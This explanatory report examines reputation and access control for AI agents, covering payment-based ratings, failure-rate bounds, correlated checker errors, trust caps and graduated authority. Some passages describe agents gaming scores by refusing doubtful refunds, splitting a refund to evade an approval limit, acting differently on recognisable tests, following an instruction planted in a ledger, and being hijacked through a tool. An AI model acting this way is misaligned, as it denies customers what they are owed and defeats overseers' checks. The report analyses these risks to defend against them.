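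Anduin's rating depends on who is asking. Suppose the kettle shop has paid a translation agent $4, and a toy shop has paid $8 to the same translation agent and $8 to a refund agent. These payments connect the kettle shop to the refund agent, and the connection counts for $4, the smallest of the three. In the most accurate version, the kettle shop's $4 counts once for every business that has paid both agents, so a second such business raises the limit to $8.

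An attacker can open any number of accounts and have them pay its own refund agent, because it gets that money back. To connect those accounts to the kettle shop, it also has to pay the translation agent, which it doesn't own, and it doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can't exceed what it has paid outside providers, however many accounts it opens.

The researchers collected records of 66.1 million payments made through x402, a payment system for software agents, on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. To test the ratings, the researchers used data from the 90 days up to 21 June to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next. They then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to place its own provider at or near the top of every buyer's list.

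| Ranking method | Buyers whose next provider came first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall popularity | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| *Anduin*, most accurate version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted about as well as counting shared customers and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Reaching first place cost $8,259, which is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, or about $10 per buyer. As in the cheating condition, whether that deters an attacker depends on what first place is worth. An attacker who expects to win more than a fifth of those buyers' spending and deliver nothing would still profit. Reaching the top 25, on lists that average 381 providers, costs only $554, which may be enough if buyers look beyond the first name.

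An attacker can also choose which buyers to target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on that buyer's list cost $291, or 2.3% of that amount.

These costs apply only if the attacker doesn't own a provider that the buyer already pays. If it does, the money its fake accounts spend there comes back to it, and the attack costs little more than fees. An operator could arrange this by running a cheap, honest translation agent for a few months, so a patient attacker can also beat this system. A payment also shows only that somebody bought a service, and the accuracy test checks whom a buyer pays next, not whether the buyer was satisfied. However, Anduin doesn't include bad reviews, so an attacker can't lower a rival's rating directly and has to outrank it.

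### Which of these problems affect a company's own log

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who can make the rules. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The kettle shop's log of its own agents belongs in the first category and ERC-8004 in the third.

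The percentages in the ERC-8004 study don't apply to the shop's log. Strangers can't write verdicts there, and nobody can create fake finance clerks for a few cents each. The shop also issues the agents' credentials, so an agent can't come back under another name. A dishonest clerk is still a danger, but the shop knows who its clerks are and can have someone else repeat their checks.

Once the shop counts customer complaints, outsiders can again influence the agent's reputation. A fraudster whose refund the agent refused can open five accounts and complain from each. The shop can require an order number for every complaint and count each order once, which applies Xiong and colleagues' advice about proof of a transaction.

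If the shop rents its agent, the supplier can withdraw a version with a bad record and offer it again as a new product. The shop should therefore keep a record for the supplier as well as for the agent. The shop also has a contract with the supplier and knows its legal name, so a supplier that cheats risks a lawsuit as well as the loss of future business.

Ten shops that pool their logs are in the middle setting. Reid and colleagues warn that each organisation in this setting loses the power to act alone, and that conflicting incentives create new failures. For example, a shop that rents out its own agent has a reason to leave that agent's failures out of the shared log.

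### Working for the score

A log becomes less informative once it is used to decide access, even without rivals or false reviews. The agent, or whoever writes its prompt and trains its model, has a reason to improve whatever is logged, which may be easier than improving the work.

Suppose the refund agent receives 100 complaints. Eighty are clearly genuine. The other 20 are doubtful, and 15 of those are genuine too. The shop's score is the share of refunds that were correct.

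| | Pays every complaint | Refuses the doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid | 100 | 80 |
| Correct refunds | 95 | 80 |
| Score | 95% | 100% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 95 | 85 |

Refusing the doubtful complaints gives the agent a perfect score and leaves 15 customers with broken kettles and no refund. This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming, because a shop that tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest score will choose the one that makes the agent refuse. Training the model on the score would also push it toward refusing. Finance can prevent this by drawing its sample from all complaints, including the ones the agent refused.

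An agent can also change how its work appears in the log. If it may refund up to $200 without approval and a customer is owed $240, it can send two refunds of $120. The log then shows two correct refunds, both within the limit, and no request for approval. To catch this, the policy engine has to add up the refunds for each order.

A language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test, and an agent may be able to recognise the made-up complaints that AWS mixes into its traffic. For example, the customers might have no order history, or the fake payment tool might always reply in the same words. Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of these test complaints and 6% of real ones. It would score 99% on the tests, above the shop's 95% bar, even though it handles only 94% of real complaints correctly.

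The shop can check for this by comparing the agent's error rate on made-up complaints with its error rate on a random sample of real ones. A large gap means the made-up complaints are too easy or the agent handles them differently, and both are reasons to give the test results less weight.

Random audits of real refunds are harder to game if finance picks which refunds to check after the payment has gone out, because nothing in the complaint can then reveal whether the refund will be audited. The audits should also cover refunds of every size. If finance checks only refunds above $100, an operator who learns this can steal $90 at a time without affecting the score. But even a perfectly random audit can sample only refunds the agent has already made. If those were all for $40 kettles, the audit can't show what the agent or its operator would do with $4,000.

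## How much should reputation count when a failure would be costly?

Even if the agent and its operator are honest and every entry in the record is true, the record may be clean only because the failures that worry the jeweller are rare and the agent hasn't yet faced a situation that would cause one.

### What 50 clean runs prove

If an agent fails each task independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% chance of failing each task therefore has a 61% chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure.

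The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

Fifty clean runs therefore can't rule out an agent that fails about once in 17 tasks. To find how many clean runs it takes to get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, fix p and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound for a long clean record is roughly 3/n. The last column shows how long finance would need at 50 checks a week.

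| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Weeks of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 600 |

A single failure would push the 30,000 up to about 47,000.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Repeating a test breaks the first assumption. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read web pages that list the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, with ten runs per chemical for each model. GPT-5-mini got all 90 runs right. If those runs are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3.3%. If ten readings of a page provide no more evidence than one, there are effectively only nine runs and the bound is 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues warn that their estimates are probably too narrow for this reason.

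*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), written with aircraft and other safety-critical systems in mind, shows that if you know nothing else about a program, a period without failures gives you only even odds that it will run for as long again before it fails. By the same reasoning, an agent that has processed 50 refunds without a failure has about an even chance of doing so for the next 50. The target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing alone would take a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to support a median time to failure that long.

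Confidence beyond what the tests support has to come from other evidence, and a supplier's good history adds only a little. If all ten of a supplier's earlier agents met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which is the same as the Beta score, gives the next one an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting it. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it falls short, even if it really is like the other ten. Repairing an agent doesn't justify the extra confidence either, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it didn't.

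Computers have made long tests much cheaper since then. At 10 cents a run, 30,000 made-up complaints would cost the shop $3,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation has made very large tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test setup is realistic and whether the software that marks the results is right. They also say they did not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

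### A million-dollar choice

A company has a task on which a failure would cost $1 million. Agent A has completed 50 similar tasks without a failure. Agent B has failed on 15 out of 3,000.

| Estimate of failure rate | Agent A | Expected loss | Agent B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate | 0% | $0 | 0.5% | $5,000 |
| Beta score's average | 1.9% | $19,200 | 0.53% | $5,300 |
| 95% upper bound | 5.8% | $58,000 | 0.77% | $7,700 |

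The recorded rates favour A, but the upper bounds strongly favour B. The middle row also favours B, so the company has reason to choose B even if it isn't especially cautious, as long as it doesn't treat no failures in 50 tasks as proof of a zero failure rate.

Choosing B could still be a mistake if the company has good evidence about similar agents. Suppose comparable agents fail on average once in 500 tasks, and the company gives that history as much weight as 500 of an agent's own tasks. A's estimated failure rate becomes 1/550, for an expected loss of $1,800, while B's becomes 16/3,500, for an expected loss of $4,600. A now has the lower expected loss. But it is difficult to decide which agents are comparable. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and a new model with a familiar name may have little in common with its predecessor.

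The upper bound is the right figure when the company couldn't survive the loss or has no such history to draw on. It is too cautious for the kettle shop's $40 refunds. The shop makes thousands of them, so its losses average out, and using the upper bound would make it turn away good agents for very little extra safety.

This caution puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A would need 388 clean runs to bring its upper bound below B's, and in the meantime B would get the work and add to its record. Suppose A's true failure rate is 0.2%, less than half of B's. A would still have only a 46% chance of completing 388 runs without a failure, and one failure would raise the requirement to more than 600 runs.

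Giving B the job may still be a mistake, despite its better bound. If the company expects to earn $4,000 from the task, the expected loss is larger than that profit even at B's recorded failure rate.

### When the check matters more than the count

*AgentReputation*, the framework for decentralised networks published in May 2026, records how strongly each outcome was verified, including how hard the check is to fool. Static analysis, in which software inspects code without running it, ranks below automated tests, and both rank below a review by experts who try to break the result. The framework keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. It counts only outcomes that match the task at hand and gives more weight to recent and strongly checked ones.

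*AgentReputation* reports no experiment but works through an example. A marketplace needs an agent to audit a smart contract that handles $10 million in assets. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts reviewed the audits by hand. A single overall score would probably favor the first agent, but *AgentReputation* ignores the debugging records and picks the second. It would reject the first agent or require a larger deposit, and suggests that the agent could build a record on less important audits under expert review.

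That is a sensible choice between the two, but the winner's record is not reassuring. If 25 of its 30 audits passed, which is close to the stated 85%, the upper bound on its failure rate is 32%. The framework requires only a standard deposit from it because its record is less uncertain, but being fairly sure that an agent fails about one audit in seven is a poor reason for less caution. Most of the protection in this example comes from the expert review of the new audit.

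Even that review may not show whether the agent missed anything. In the example, the agent finds four vulnerabilities, the reviewers confirm them and the agent's record improves, but there could be a fifth. To check, the reviewers would have to search the contract themselves, which is the job the marketplace hired the agent to do.

*AgentReputation* ranks checks without giving them numbers, and lists measuring their strength as an open problem. For a clean record, one approach is to plant known errors and see what share c of them the check catches. A failure then shows up in the record with probability c × p instead of p, so the upper bound becomes

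(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ÷ c

After 50 clean verdicts, the bound is 6.5% if the check catches 90% of failures and 19% if it catches 30%, so a clean verdict from the weaker check gives about a third as much evidence as one from the stronger check. These bounds hold only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Because agents can learn to pass familiar tests, *AgentReputation* recommends generating new ones continually.

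### From small tasks to large ones

On pages with a single hazard statement, all three of Tunctürk and colleagues' models were perfect. On pages with two or more, GPT-5-mini was still perfect, but Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of 69 runs and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 of 70. Anyone who had built up a record on the easy pages would have thought the three models equally good. (The easy group contained only two substances, so this is an illustration more than an estimate.)

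Large tasks are often harder simply because they are longer. If an agent makes a serious mistake on one tool call in 400, a refund that takes 8 calls goes wrong 2% of the time, but a contract that takes 400 calls goes wrong 63% of the time.

Large tasks also attract more determined opponents. Someone who would send a borrowed photo to get $40 might forge a receipt and a valuer's letter to get $4,000, so the agent may face more convincing fakes than any it has had to judge. If the operator is dishonest, the cheating condition from the marketplace example is also most likely to hold for a large task.

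Littlewood and Strigini argued that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to use an estimate from one environment to predict reliability in another. *AgentReputation* applies the same principle to its cards, which separate an agent's record by kind of work. But its example of 30 audits doesn't give the value of the contracts, and audits of 30 contracts worth $10,000 each would be weak evidence about how an agent would handle one worth $10 million. An organization that adopts the cards should also separate them by contract value.

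### Checking the work instead of the worker

If somebody can check a result before it takes effect, the agent's reputation matters much less. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples of work that a delegator can accept without trusting the agent. For open-ended research, by contrast, the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

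How much is a check worth? If it catches a share c of failures before they do any damage, it saves on average

c × probability of failure × loss

With a check that catches 90% of failures, that gives the following limits.

| Task | Failure rate | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $40 refund | 2% | $0.72 |
| $4,000 refund | 2% | $72 |
| $1 million task, agent B | 0.5% (recorded) | $4,500 |
| $1 million task, agent A | 5.8% (upper bound) | $52,000 |

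For a $40 refund, a slightly better record can reasonably determine whether anyone opens the box. For the $1 million task, it would still be worth spending $450, enough to pay someone for a few hours, to check an agent ten times as reliable as B. At that scale, a good record can make checking cheaper but rarely makes it unnecessary.

If an action can't be undone, it has to be checked before the agent takes it. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter limits on such actions, which include deleting a database or sending an email outside the company.

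Human approval is the usual answer when no automatic check exists. Tunctürk and colleagues treat a human reviewer as another component with a failure rate, although they don't test one. That rate probably depends on the workload. With agent B, the reviewer would see 199 good proposals for every bad one, and after a week she may approve the bad one without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues think it crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee before fatigue causes too many errors. They also point out that monitoring an agent on high-consequence work may cost so much that hiring a human to do the work is cheaper.

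Some jobs can be done in stages. A company that owes a supplier $1 million can have the agent send $1,000 first and wait for the supplier to confirm that it arrived. If the agent has the wrong account number, the company loses $1,000. This works because the same mistake would affect both payments and is visible after the first. It wouldn't catch an agent that gets the account right but the final amount wrong, and it doesn't help with deleting a database, where even a partial deletion does harm.

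A company can also deploy a new system before it has all the evidence it would like. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems might enter service under looser requirements. They want whoever allows this to say openly that it is a decision about acceptable risk, and not to stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

### Why a second agent adds less than it seems

Having a second agent check B's work can reduce the expected loss, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks. If B fails on 0.5% of tasks, and the checker has a 0.5% error rate that is no higher on the tasks where B fails, a failure gets past both once in 40,000 tasks. The expected loss on the $1 million task then falls from $5,000 to $25.

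Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can be false even for two programs that separate teams wrote. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Imagine that 99% of tasks are easy and each agent fails on 0.1% of them, while 1% are hard and each agent fails on 40% of those. Each agent's overall failure rate is still about 0.5%. The chance that both fail on the same task is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.16%

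The expected loss is then $1,600, or 64 times the $25. The second agent cuts the loss by about two-thirds, which is useful but far less than the 99.5% calculated by multiplication.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a simplified mathematical model of multi-agent systems, puts the same idea into a formula. If a checker normally catches a share q of failures, and ρ is the probability that it shares the cause of the failure, it effectively catches

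q × (1 − ρ)

A checker that catches 90% of unrelated failures but shares the cause half the time catches only 45%.

Language models seem to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore provide less variety than it appears to.

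The 60% isn't a value for ρ, because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happened. Exam questions also differ from payments. The study's results on grading apply more directly to reputation scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. If a shop has a model write the verdicts in its log, the model will record some of the agent's failures as successes.

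*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether review by a different model catches more errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that same model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. That wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Song is the only author and had to exclude one run whose origin was uncertain. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, which is far too many for a $1 million task.

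Voting has its own problems. Tunctürk and colleagues combined their three models by majority, so two had to agree on each hazard statement. The vote was wrong in 1 of 90 runs, while GPT-5-mini alone was never wrong. A difference of one run means little, but two weaker agents can clearly outvote a better one. The software that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails once in 1,000 tasks and nothing catches the error, the expected loss on the $1 million task is at least $1,000, however many agents vote. Unanimity is even weaker evidence when the agents are copies of a single model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that copies tend to share errors and can agree on a wrong answer.

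A second agent can still be worth paying for. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that independent review improved results on two benchmarks in all four designs tested, and raised costs by at most 25%. Asking an agent to recheck its own work brought limited gains for the cost. In the successful examples, the reviewer wrote a test for a case the first agent had overlooked, and the test failed. A failed test is good evidence whichever model wrote it, so a company should prefer a second agent that can run tests to one that only gives an opinion.

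### Deposits and penalties

The deposits that *AgentReputation* requires can't prevent an honest mistake, and they may cover only part of the loss. For example, a $100,000 deposit would leave $900,000 of a customer's $1 million loss uncovered.

Payments can also discourage agents from overstating their reliability. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a film company that wants to hire a data centre to render images. The finished images are worth 300 to the company, and a failed attempt is worth nothing.

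| Agent | Cost of attempting the job | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 90% | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 100% | 100 |

Agent 2 is the best choice. In an ordinary second-price auction, the winner would receive the job's value minus what the next-best choice would have contributed. If agent 1 falsely claims a 100% chance of success, it wins and receives 300 − 120 = 180. Its cost is 100, so it makes a profit of 80 whether or not the images arrive.

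An earlier mechanism by Porter and colleagues fixes this by delaying payment until the outcome is known. Agent 1 would receive 180 if it succeeded and pay 120 if it failed. If its true chance of success were 50%, it would collect 30 on average but spend 100 on the attempt, so lying would give it an expected loss of 70.

Ramchurn and colleagues extend this to cases where the agent misjudges itself. A data centre may sincerely believe that its images are good enough when the customer can't use them. They therefore estimate the chance of success from everyone's reports, typically as a weighted average:

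trust in agent j = Σ (weight of reporter l × l's estimate for agent j)

Suppose agent 1 puts its own chance of success at 100%, the film company puts it at 50% and another customer at 60%, and these estimates have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Trust in agent 1 is then 63%, its expected contribution is 300 × 0.63 − 100 = 89, and agent 2 keeps the job. Ramchurn and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, reporting honestly is in each agent's interest.

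Those assumptions are demanding. Each agent has to act to maximise its expected income, assuming that the other agents report honestly. With language models, the incentive has to influence their operators, who may not know the true success rate either. The parties also have to accept a verdict on whether the job succeeded, since the payment depends on it.

The penalties become very large for expensive tasks. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, an agent that fails owes what the next-best agent was expected to contribute. If the job is worth $1 million and the next-best agent was expected to contribute $900,000, the failing agent owes $900,000. Few operators could pay that, and a newcomer almost certainly couldn't. The penalty would need to be even larger if the failure also caused damage, because this example assumes that a failed job produces no value but does no harm.

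Combining the reports cautiously can also undo the guarantee of honesty. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) shows that paying agents after the outcome keeps them honest about trust only if the formula for combining reports is multilinear, meaning that the result changes linearly with each report when the others are fixed. A weighted average meets this condition, but taking the lowest report, as a cautious buyer might, does not.

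Finding the best allocation is also slow. Ramchurn and colleagues' method took up to a minute for 6 tasks and 50 agents, but hours for 8 tasks and 70 agents. Such delays are acceptable when assigning a few large contracts, but too long for a queue of refunds.

### Capping what a bad agent can take

A market can limit how much money is at risk if an agent fails, instead of estimating how likely the agent is to fail. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), an October proposal with a working prototype, does this for agents that pay one another on a blockchain. Like Anduin, Circle's payment-based ranking, AgentValve follows chains of trust between agents, but it uses them to block payments.

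Suppose the kettle shop trusts a translation agent with up to $50, and the translation agent trusts an unfamiliar refund agent with up to $20. The shop can then pay the refund agent at most $20 through that chain. The payment reserves $20 of trust on both links, so nobody else can rely on that trust until the shop reports back. A good report releases the reservation and creates a new $20 link directly from the shop to the refund agent. A bad report permanently destroys the reserved trust. If the shop doesn't report by the deadline, the system releases the reservation without adding any trust.

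The refund agent can create 10,000 fake identities that vouch for one another, but money from honest buyers can reach them only through the $20 link. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any moment, honest buyers can't have more at risk with dishonest providers than the total trust that honest agents have extended to those providers. A new provider gets its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so a fake provider must spend $20 to gain $20 of trust.

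In simulated attacks with 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Under two simpler rules, which added up everyone's feedback or reported sales, the amount grew 10,000-fold. The result follows from the proof, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

This protection also causes the system to refuse many payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026, and tried 100 payments. With generous limits on the length and number of chains, the system allowed 50. It refused 44 because no combination of chains had enough trust, and 6 because of the limits. In a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, it allowed all 100. Most refusals therefore happened because agents have few connections so far, which again affects newcomers most.

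The limit applies only to the amount at risk at one moment, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that losses can add up over time. If buyers don't notice bad work before the deadline, the system restores the trust and the same provider can take the money again. The kettle shop often learns of a bad refund only when a box comes back, so it would need a long deadline, which would tie up trust for longer. The limit also covers only the payment. If the shop pays $5 to have a supply contract translated and a mistranslated clause costs it $1 million, AgentValve limits the loss of the $5 but not the $1 million.

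Good reports also raise the limit. Suppose the shop always pays the refund agent as much as the system allows and is satisfied each time. The limit doubles from $20 to $40 to $80, and after 16 payments it is over $1.3 million, even though 16 clean runs still leave an upper bound of 17% on the failure rate. The shop can avoid this by keeping its purchases small, but AgentValve doesn't require this. If the shop can't afford to lose more than $5,000, it has to set that ceiling itself.

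## Should a good record widen an agent's access, or only a bad record narrow it?

The kettle shop has already raised its refund agent's limit once, from $50 to $200, after 200 checked refunds. Suppose that over the next six months, finance checks another 1,300 refunds and finds 1,274 correct, which is still 98%. The agent pays refunds of up to $200 alone. For refunds between $200 and $500, it makes a proposal that a clerk approves or rejects. The payment tool blocks the agent from paying refunds above $500, so staff handle those.

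In return for the six good months, the team that runs the agent asks for a $1,000 ceiling instead of $500, no more approvals between $200 and $500, and a new tool for changing the bank details on a customer's account. People disagree about whether the record should count towards any of these requests.

### Three positions

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents with high reputations work with minimal intervention and restrict those with low ones, an approach they call graduated authority. The best argument for this is that any fixed limit is wrong for some agents. A limit that is safe for a bad agent wastes a good one's time, and if six good months don't loosen it, the shop will keep paying a clerk for the same checks indefinitely. Graduated authority also gives operators a reason to take care, because a damaged reputation loses them future work.

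The proposal is more cautious than the term "minimal intervention" suggests. An agent that scores above the threshold can get standing permissions, which last beyond a single task, only for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, the agent gets access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, and sometimes a human must approve it first. The jeweller's agent probably couldn't get standing permission to send $4,000 refunds, however good its score.

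The second position ties access to the current task regardless of the agent's record, so an agent with a perfect record would get the same permission as one with no record. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare in August 2026, limits what the agent can access before each task starts. Someone writes a permission template for each kind of task. The software then removes anything that either the agent or the person who started the task isn't allowed to do, and applies the data owner's rules. For one refund, the result might be permission to read order 1181, read the returns policy, and pay at most $120 to the card that paid for the kettle, all within ten minutes.

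During the task, access can only shrink. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. The software holds the report back until it has closed the agent's connections to the processor and its support desk. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the request fails because the connection is already closed. This works even if the agent is deceived, so the company doesn't have to predict whether it will be.

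This model still uses history, because the software reviews the logs and proposes changes to the templates. It proposes removing a permission that goes unused over many successful runs. It proposes adding one if the same denial keeps coming up in tasks that fail and the permission fits the task. A person decides whether to accept each change, which applies only to future tasks. Wider access therefore depends on evidence that the work needs it, and the refund agent could lose permissions after six perfect months if it hadn't used them.

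Task limits don't check whether the customer's claim is true, though. The fraudster with the borrowed photo is the customer on the order, so his $40 refund fits the template. Silverlock also concedes that broad restrictions will block harmless work, and it presents a reference architecture but no measurements of agents running under it.

Joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK allows a good record to support a wider role for an agent but leaves the decision to people. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026), recommends giving each agent the minimum privileges its task requires and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends "graduated autonomy", with access that expands or contracts after continuous evaluation, and reputation scores. It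 mentions lowering the scores after unusual behaviour but doesn't mention raising them. Under the guidance, an agent approved for low-risk work must not be able to progress to riskier work by itself. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

In their September review, Surapani and colleagues take a third position, in which no score can lift certain prohibitions, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval. Within those rules, they would use a score to decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval or logging. One reason for keeping the prohibitions fixed is that an attacker can try again. A defence that fails a few percent of the time may be acceptable for answer quality, but not for an irreversible payment.

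The score rates the risk of an action, not the agent's reputation. It depends on what the action does, what data or systems it touches, whether untrusted text influenced it, how authority reached the agent, and whether the action departs from the agent's usual behaviour. Only the last factor uses the agent's history. A company could add a reputation score as another factor, so that a good record would spare the agent some approvals without expanding what it may do.

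### A higher ceiling, fewer approvals or a new tool

The three requests put different things at risk, and the six months provide different amounts of evidence about each.

The evidence is strongest for dropping the approvals, because the agent has already done this exact work with a clerk watching. Suppose it proposed 300 refunds between $200 and $500, averaging $300, and six were wrong. Paying all six would have cost $1,800. If the clerk caught four, the approvals saved $1,200. At five minutes each, the 300 approvals took 25 hours, which costs $750 at $30 an hour. The approvals pay for themselves only if the clerk catches at least three of the six, so whether to drop them depends on how many errors the clerk catches as well as how many the agent makes.

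There is no direct evidence for raising the ceiling, because the agent has never handled a refund above $500, and larger refunds may attract more sophisticated fraud. But the shop can raise the ceiling and keep the approvals, which has little downside and gives the agent a record of handling larger refunds. Granting both requests for these refunds at once would be a mistake, because the agent would start paying them without approval before it had any such record.

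The new tool is the most dangerous of the three. The 1,274 correct refunds came from an agent that couldn't change bank details. Refunds can now go only to the account the customer has on file. An agent with both tools could change the account and then send the refund to it, which neither tool allows by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. The shop could test the new tool separately, have a clerk approve each change, and forbid the agent from using both tools for the same customer within a week. That last rule should hold whatever the agent's score.

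Here is roughly how the three positions would treat the requests.

| Request | Graduated authority | Access set by the task | Fixed rules, with a score inside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from $500 to $1,000 | Yes, if the shop considers $1,000 low-stakes and the score is high enough | Only if the policy owner changes the refund template | Only if a person changes the rule |
| No approval from $200 to $500 | Yes, above a set score | The template decides | The score may decide |
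| Tool for changing bank details | Perhaps, with approval for each use | Only in a task whose template includes it | Only if a person adds it |

The middle row is less certain than it looks for the third position. Surapani and colleagues list payments among the actions that always need the owner's renewed approval, along with deletions and messages to outsiders. Taken literally, this rule would require a clerk to approve all 100 of the shop's daily refunds, including the ones for $40. But in their own example, a user asks an agent to book a flight for at most $1,500, and a policy engine checks the $847 payment against that limit without asking the user again. The sensible reading is that a person can approve a narrow task in advance. If so, the three positions differ less than they first appear to.

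### A good record doesn't bind a hijacked agent

The main objection to rewarding good conduct with access is that even if all 1,274 correct refunds are genuine, the agent could still do something terrible tomorrow because someone has changed it or taken it over. A person who has been honest for years usually has some reason to stay honest, but an agent that reads a planted instruction may follow it on its first day or its thousandth.

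The six agencies describe how this could happen. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its work. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because every action ran under the trusted agent's name. The scenario is invented, but it shows a real weakness in reputation scores, which would stay high during such an attack and so couldn't stop it.

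Tomašev and colleagues say the system should immediately cancel an agent's permissions along the whole delegation chain if its reputation drops suddenly or software detects suspicious behaviour. This is only a partial answer, because it limits the damage only after somebody or something has noticed a problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. This would catch a swapped program but not an instruction planted in a customer's email, which doesn't change the code.

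Before widening access, the shop should ask what a hijacked agent could do with it before anyone noticed. If the agent sent one fraudulent refund a minute for an hour, the shop could lose $12,000 with a limit of $200 per refund, or $30,000 with a limit of $500. A rule that the agent can't pay out more than $6,000 a day without approval would leave room for the usual $4,000 and cap the daily loss at $6,000 under either limit. If the shop can bear that loss, it can reasonably use the agent's good record to choose between $200 and $500. If it can't, it should lower the daily cap and not let any score raise it.

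Ordinary changes are easier to deal with than hijackings because the shop can retest the agent whenever it edits the prompt or changes the model. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that the work can change too. A message may still be in a queue when its recipient changes or someone withdraws the approval to send it, so the policy engine has to check again just before sending. It also has to recheck a refund that a clerk approved on Friday if the customer's replacement kettle arrives on Saturday.

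### When the clerk stops reading

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a person involved to review, approve and monitor what agents do. Having that person approve everything would reduce reliance on past conduct, which is a weak guarantee, but someone who sees a long stream of harmless requests may stop reading them. Silverlock argues that an approval that is always granted trains people to ignore the one request that matters, and compares this with Windows User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many actions that they learned to click through.

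This seems right, but it is an argument from a similar case. Surapani and colleagues also warn of mechanical approval, but neither they nor Silverlock measures how carefully people review agents' requests or how that changes as reviewers gain experience. Surapani and colleagues call the right number of requests an unresolved research question. Too many requests make people careless, and with too few, a request may come after the agent has taken a step nobody can undo.

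They also mention that tired users grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. If the official rules never relax, people may relax them anyway. A clerk who ticks "always allow" on a busy afternoon widens the agent's access without a score, a threshold or a daily cap. An organization that decides in advance what access a good record earns at least knows what it has granted. This is a better argument for position one than the time it saves.

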